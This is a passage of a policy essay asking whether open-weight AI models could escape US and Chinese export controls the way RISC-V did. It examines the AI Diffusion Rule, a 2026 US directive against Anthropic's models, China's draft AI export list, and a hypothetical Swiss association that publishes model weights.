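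At first the project cited only "various compliance requirements". Another maintainer, James Bottomley, then published the legal advice, which It's FOSS reproduced. Under that advice, no one could be a maintainer if their employer was on the US Treasury's main sanctions list, or was owned or controlled by a company on it. Bottomley (2024) told one of the removed developers that all of Linux's infrastructure and many of its maintainers were in the United States and "we can't ignore the requirements of US law". He hoped the Treasury would not also make the project remove code the Russians had already written.

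PyTorch admitted Huawei and Linux dropped Russian maintainers, but both projects come under the Linux Foundation, so its location cannot explain the difference. The projects were responding to different US measures. Huawei is on the Entity List, whose rules now allow standards work, while the Russian maintainers were dropped because of Treasury sanctions, which restrict dealings with a company much more broadly.

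If the Treasury sanctioned a Chinese member of RISC-V International in this way, being based in Switzerland might save the association from having to expel that member. But Bottomley's explanation was about American servers and people, and the association depends on both too. Its American engineers would have to stop working with the sanctioned member or persuade the association to remove it, so the association might be unable to function normally even if it kept the member.

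### Where the controls still bite

The US government has other ways to hold back a Chinese RISC-V company, which still needs a factory to make its chips. Factories in China have trouble buying the most advanced equipment because of US restrictions from 2022, which BIS tightened in 2023. The best factories abroad use American technology, which can bring the chips they make under the EAR.

Designers also need software to lay out and check their circuits, and American companies sell much of the best. In May 2025, BIS told leading suppliers that they needed licences to sell this software to China. The requirement affected Chinese designers whichever instruction set they used, until BIS withdrew it in early July.

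BIS can also restrict individual companies. The lawmakers' letter mentions Biren, a Chinese AI chip designer that was reportedly working with RISC-V and was already on the Entity List. In January 2025, BIS added Sophgo, which designs RISC-V processors, to the list. A few months earlier, a chip made for Sophgo by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had reportedly been found in a Huawei AI processor, though Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. Sophgo can still download the RISC-V manuals, but its suppliers now need a licence to supply it with any chips, software or equipment covered by the EAR.

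## Could open-source AI escape national controls in the same way?

Open-source AI could escape national controls only in part. Once a developer has published a model, no government can recall the copies, just as none can recall the RISC-V manuals. But training a new model requires expensive chips, and one company usually holds the model until release. A government therefore has several chances to stop it before outsiders can copy it, and having a steward in Switzerland would remove few of them.

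### The argument and who makes it

"Open-source AI" usually means open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own hardware.

In October 2023, Senator Mark Warner told Reuters he feared that export-control law was not equipped for open-source technology, including AI and chip designs like RISC-V. Kyle Mitchell, in *Understanding "RISC-y Business"*, a response to the same Reuters story, saw a "ragged, 'open'-shaped hole" in the controls. But he doubted that policymakers wanted one policy for everything open. He thought they wanted different results for ordinary cloud software, generative AI and RISC-V, and would accept slower progress overall to keep a lead over rivals. In April 2025, Ansgar Baums predicted a crackdown on open-source AI as well as chips, Export Compliance Daily reported.

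Neither Mitchell nor Baums mentions the move to Switzerland, so the argument that AI could follow RISC-V's route is a reconstruction. It has four steps:

1. The technology is public, so foreigners can use it without asking anyone.
2. The organisation that looks after it can move to another country.
3. A government that restricts it pushes the work abroad and loses influence over it.
4. The government gains no control in return, because everyone already has the technology.

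The RISC-V case is better evidence for the effect of publishing than for the effect of moving abroad, since the published specification was already outside US export controls when the organization was incorporated in Delaware. For AI, the main question is therefore whether developers can keep publishing, and moving abroad matters only if it helps them do so.

### How a model differs from a specification

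Unlike the RISC-V specification, a published model is a finished product. The main obstacle to using it is hardware. Graham Webster writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Training one costs far more. In this respect, a model escapes national controls more completely than RISC-V does, which gives governments a stronger reason to act before its release.

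People who have today's weights can adapt them, but they can't train a frontier successor without very large numbers of advanced chips. Extending RISC-V, by contrast, mostly takes engineers' time. OpenAI used roughly 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for GPT-4, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, which put the cost of 50,000 of the newer H100 chips at about $1.25 billion. Leading labs have since gone well beyond that scale.

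Competing companies in several countries share RISC-V drafts before release, mostly in public. An AI company normally keeps its unreleased weights on servers it controls, so officials know which company to give an order to.

They also have time to give it, because a company can train and test a model for months before anyone outside has a copy. The comparison is weakest here, because RISC-V's openness depends on having no such period of secrecy.

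### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has already tried to control AI model weights through the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration published in January 2025. The rule also sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced AI chips: eighteen allies could buy them almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and countries under US arms embargoes, including China, could not buy them at all.

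The rule also restricted the weights of closed models trained above a computing threshold (10²⁶ operations, according to CSIS), but it exempted open-weight models. Companies could not export the restricted weights to the embargoed countries. Elsewhere, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, only companies headquartered in the top tier could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards.

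A developer could therefore exempt a model from the rule by releasing it openly. CSIS called this an "escape hatch" and warned that it would encourage the capped countries, which included Switzerland, to invest in open-source AI, with China likely to lead.

I think the incentive CSIS described was real but would have been weak for the leading American companies. They earn money by selling access to their models, and giving one away to avoid a licence application would cost them much of that income. The exemption would have mattered more to a government-backed laboratory in a capped country, which might value independence over sales.

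The prediction was never properly tested. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule and promised a simpler replacement. In the summer of 2026, BIS was still not enforcing the licence requirement for weights, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

### Could an American AI company leave?

A company that wanted to escape US control without giving its model away would have to leave the US. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the president could use existing powers to stop it from leaving, and probably would.

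To be independent of Washington, the company would need to take its chips, money, staff and unpublished weights abroad. Moving controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if the company keeps them, so export controls can prevent the move. The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to freeze funds or block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Neither step needs a vote in Congress.

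Secrecy would not work either. Smugglers often move chips a few thousand at a time, while Redwood estimates that a frontier company would have to move millions. If the company left its chips behind, it would need new ones, and Washington could threaten to cut off American equipment and software to any manufacturer that supplied them. The company would also lose access to American banks and to any foreign bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States.

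Redwood's argument is persuasive for chips and money but less certain for model weights, because Redwood does not discuss whether a company could rely on the Act's exemption for information. Even if it could, export controls would give the government another way to stop a private transfer.

Redwood writes about companies that want to stay at the frontier and does not mention RISC-V. The RISC-V Foundation could leave for Switzerland because it had little to move. A non-profit that looked after published models could probably move just as easily, but it could not take a company's data centres with it, so it would still depend on someone else for the next model.

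### What Washington did to Anthropic

The US government can act quickly against a closed model. On 12 June 2026, days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic announced that the government had directed it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*. The company withdrew both models.

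Members of Congress understood the directive to be an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to notify a particular company of a new licence requirement. The directive required a licence to export or transfer the models to foreign persons anywhere in the world, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

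Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that a second letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the letter also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but not Fable 5. The Commerce Department ended the whole order on 30 June.

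The legal basis was doubtful. Users of a model like this send requests to a server, usually in the United States, and get answers back, so the weights never leave the country. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the letter did not identify any controlled information that the models would release. BIS had previously said that potential access to technology does not count as a release.

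But the order worked because Anthropic held the only authorised copies and could switch off access. If it had published the weights on the day of release, a letter three days later would have been useless. Even a letter before release might not have prevented publication unless BIS had first narrowed the exclusion for published technology.

An American developer can therefore still escape these controls by publishing, without leaving California. The main obstacle is that the leading American companies don't want to publish. Webster notes that they keep even their older models closed.

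### China's checkpoint before release

The most capable open-weight models come from China, so Beijing's rules matter more to the future of open AI than Washington's. On 16 October 2026, the Chinese commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports in Announcement No. 48 (MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026)). The proposal covers technologies for large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing, but not technology already public through open-source release or academic papers.

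The draft treats a new open release, unlike one that is already public, as an export. The developer gets an automatic licence more or less on reporting the release, according to the ministry's explanation in Xie and Huang (2026), *商务部详解修订〈中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录〉*. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad also counts as an export, but letting foreigners use one through an app, a website or an API (a connection between their software and the developer's servers) does not.

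The thresholds are high. For large models, they include training with more than 10²⁶ operations, more than two trillion parameters, or performance among the top ten in the world. Alina Maria Stan (2026) reported these thresholds in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, citing a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster. The draft would also ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", whatever their size.

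The list is only a proposal, but a temporary registration requirement took effect on the day of the announcement. It applies when a Chinese exporter transfers a listed technology to a foreign owner or licenses it for use abroad, and when the technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign entity. It also covers exports already under way.

Within a week, Yuyuan Tantian said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". The companies did not immediately confirm this to Reuters, so the evidence that the process runs smoothly comes from an account with an interest in making that claim. Public comments closed on 15 November. As of early December, the ministries do not appear to have published a final list.

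China's draft is stricter on open-weight models than the American AI Diffusion Rule, although Yuyuan Tantian, in contrasting the two approaches, implied that China's was more open. The American rule exempted these models outright, while the Chinese draft requires developers to report a release first. The automatic licence is a small burden on developers today, but officials could later stop issuing it automatically.

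They could also intervene without the list. Webster wrote two months before the proposal that the Chinese government could certainly stop companies from releasing weights "through legal or other means". He inferred that it had not yet seen an unacceptable risk in the models it had allowed companies to release. He also saw good reasons for it to allow releases, since open models bring Chinese companies attention and customers and undercut expensive American ones. After the proposal, Catherine Thorbecke similarly argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was not shutting off the supply but was making clear that it could.

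### An example: a Swiss association releases a model

Suppose an AI lab worries that its government will soon restrict open models. The lab helps found an association in Zurich and plans to give it the weights of the lab's next model to publish. The table shows where a government could stop the plan.

| Stage | If the lab is American | If the lab is Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Getting chips | Washington can block exports of chips to sites abroad | Washington can restrict the chips the lab buys |
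| Training and testing | Washington can put legal or political pressure on the company | Beijing can order the company to stop |
| Sending unpublished weights to Zurich | BIS can require a licence | The lab must register if the technology is on the draft list, and may later need a licence |
| Publishing the weights from Zurich | The Swiss government could intervene; BIS would probably need a new rule | The Swiss government could intervene; Beijing could still press the lab to withdraw the model |
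| After people have downloaded copies | No government can recall them all | No government can recall them all |
| Training the next model | The lab needs chips again | The lab needs chips again |

The third row is the weak point in the plan. An American lab that first sends its weights privately to a foreign association creates an export that BIS can control, which it would avoid by publishing the weights itself. A Chinese lab has a similar problem. The draft promises automatic licences for open-source release, but transferring a model's ownership abroad already requires registration, and the ministries have not said that such a transfer would also get an automatic licence.

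In both cases, the association makes the release easier to stop. The association would help only if the lab delivered the weights before its government acted. It could then publish them even if the government had since forbidden the lab to do so, though the lab's managers might face penalties at home.

The association could avoid the transfer by training the model itself in Switzerland. It would then need its own chips, and the best ones depend on American technology. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited all of Switzerland to importing the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips through 2027, not counting small orders and purchases by specially approved buyers. BIS is not enforcing that cap, but it could impose another.

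### Copies that no one can recall

A supporter of the precedent argument could accept all of this but reply that governments are too late. Thousands of people already have the weights of capable models, and an order to DeepSeek or to an association in Zurich would not delete their copies. If one government stops its labs from publishing, labs elsewhere may release models that are just as good. The restricting country would then lose its influence over open AI without keeping the technology from anyone.

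The first half of this reply is correct, but how much it matters depends on the government's aim. If it wants to stop anyone from gaining a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, a single release can defeat that aim permanently, because the model does not become less capable with age. If it wants to stay ahead of a rival, an old model matters less. Mitchell describes this second aim as keeping a gap between what everyone has and the cutting edge. A government can maintain that gap by delaying releases, even if every model eventually becomes public. RISC-V is different here too, since an old instruction set stays useful for as long as people write software for it.

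The second half of the reply depends on how many countries can produce an equivalent model, and for now few can. CSIS names China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States among the countries where leading AI research takes place, and a lab anywhere else would need many chips to join them. A single government can't keep an ability secret if another lets its companies publish it, but a small group of governments might if they agreed to.

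No such agreement exists, which is the best support for the precedent argument. Washington cannot stop a Chinese lab from publishing a model it has already trained. The US government can only test the model, discourage Americans from using it and limit the chips available for the next one. According to Webster, American and British government evaluators tested the hacking abilities of recent Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, in July 2026 and rated them well behind the frontier. Beijing had already allowed the open models to be released by then, so anyone could get a copy.
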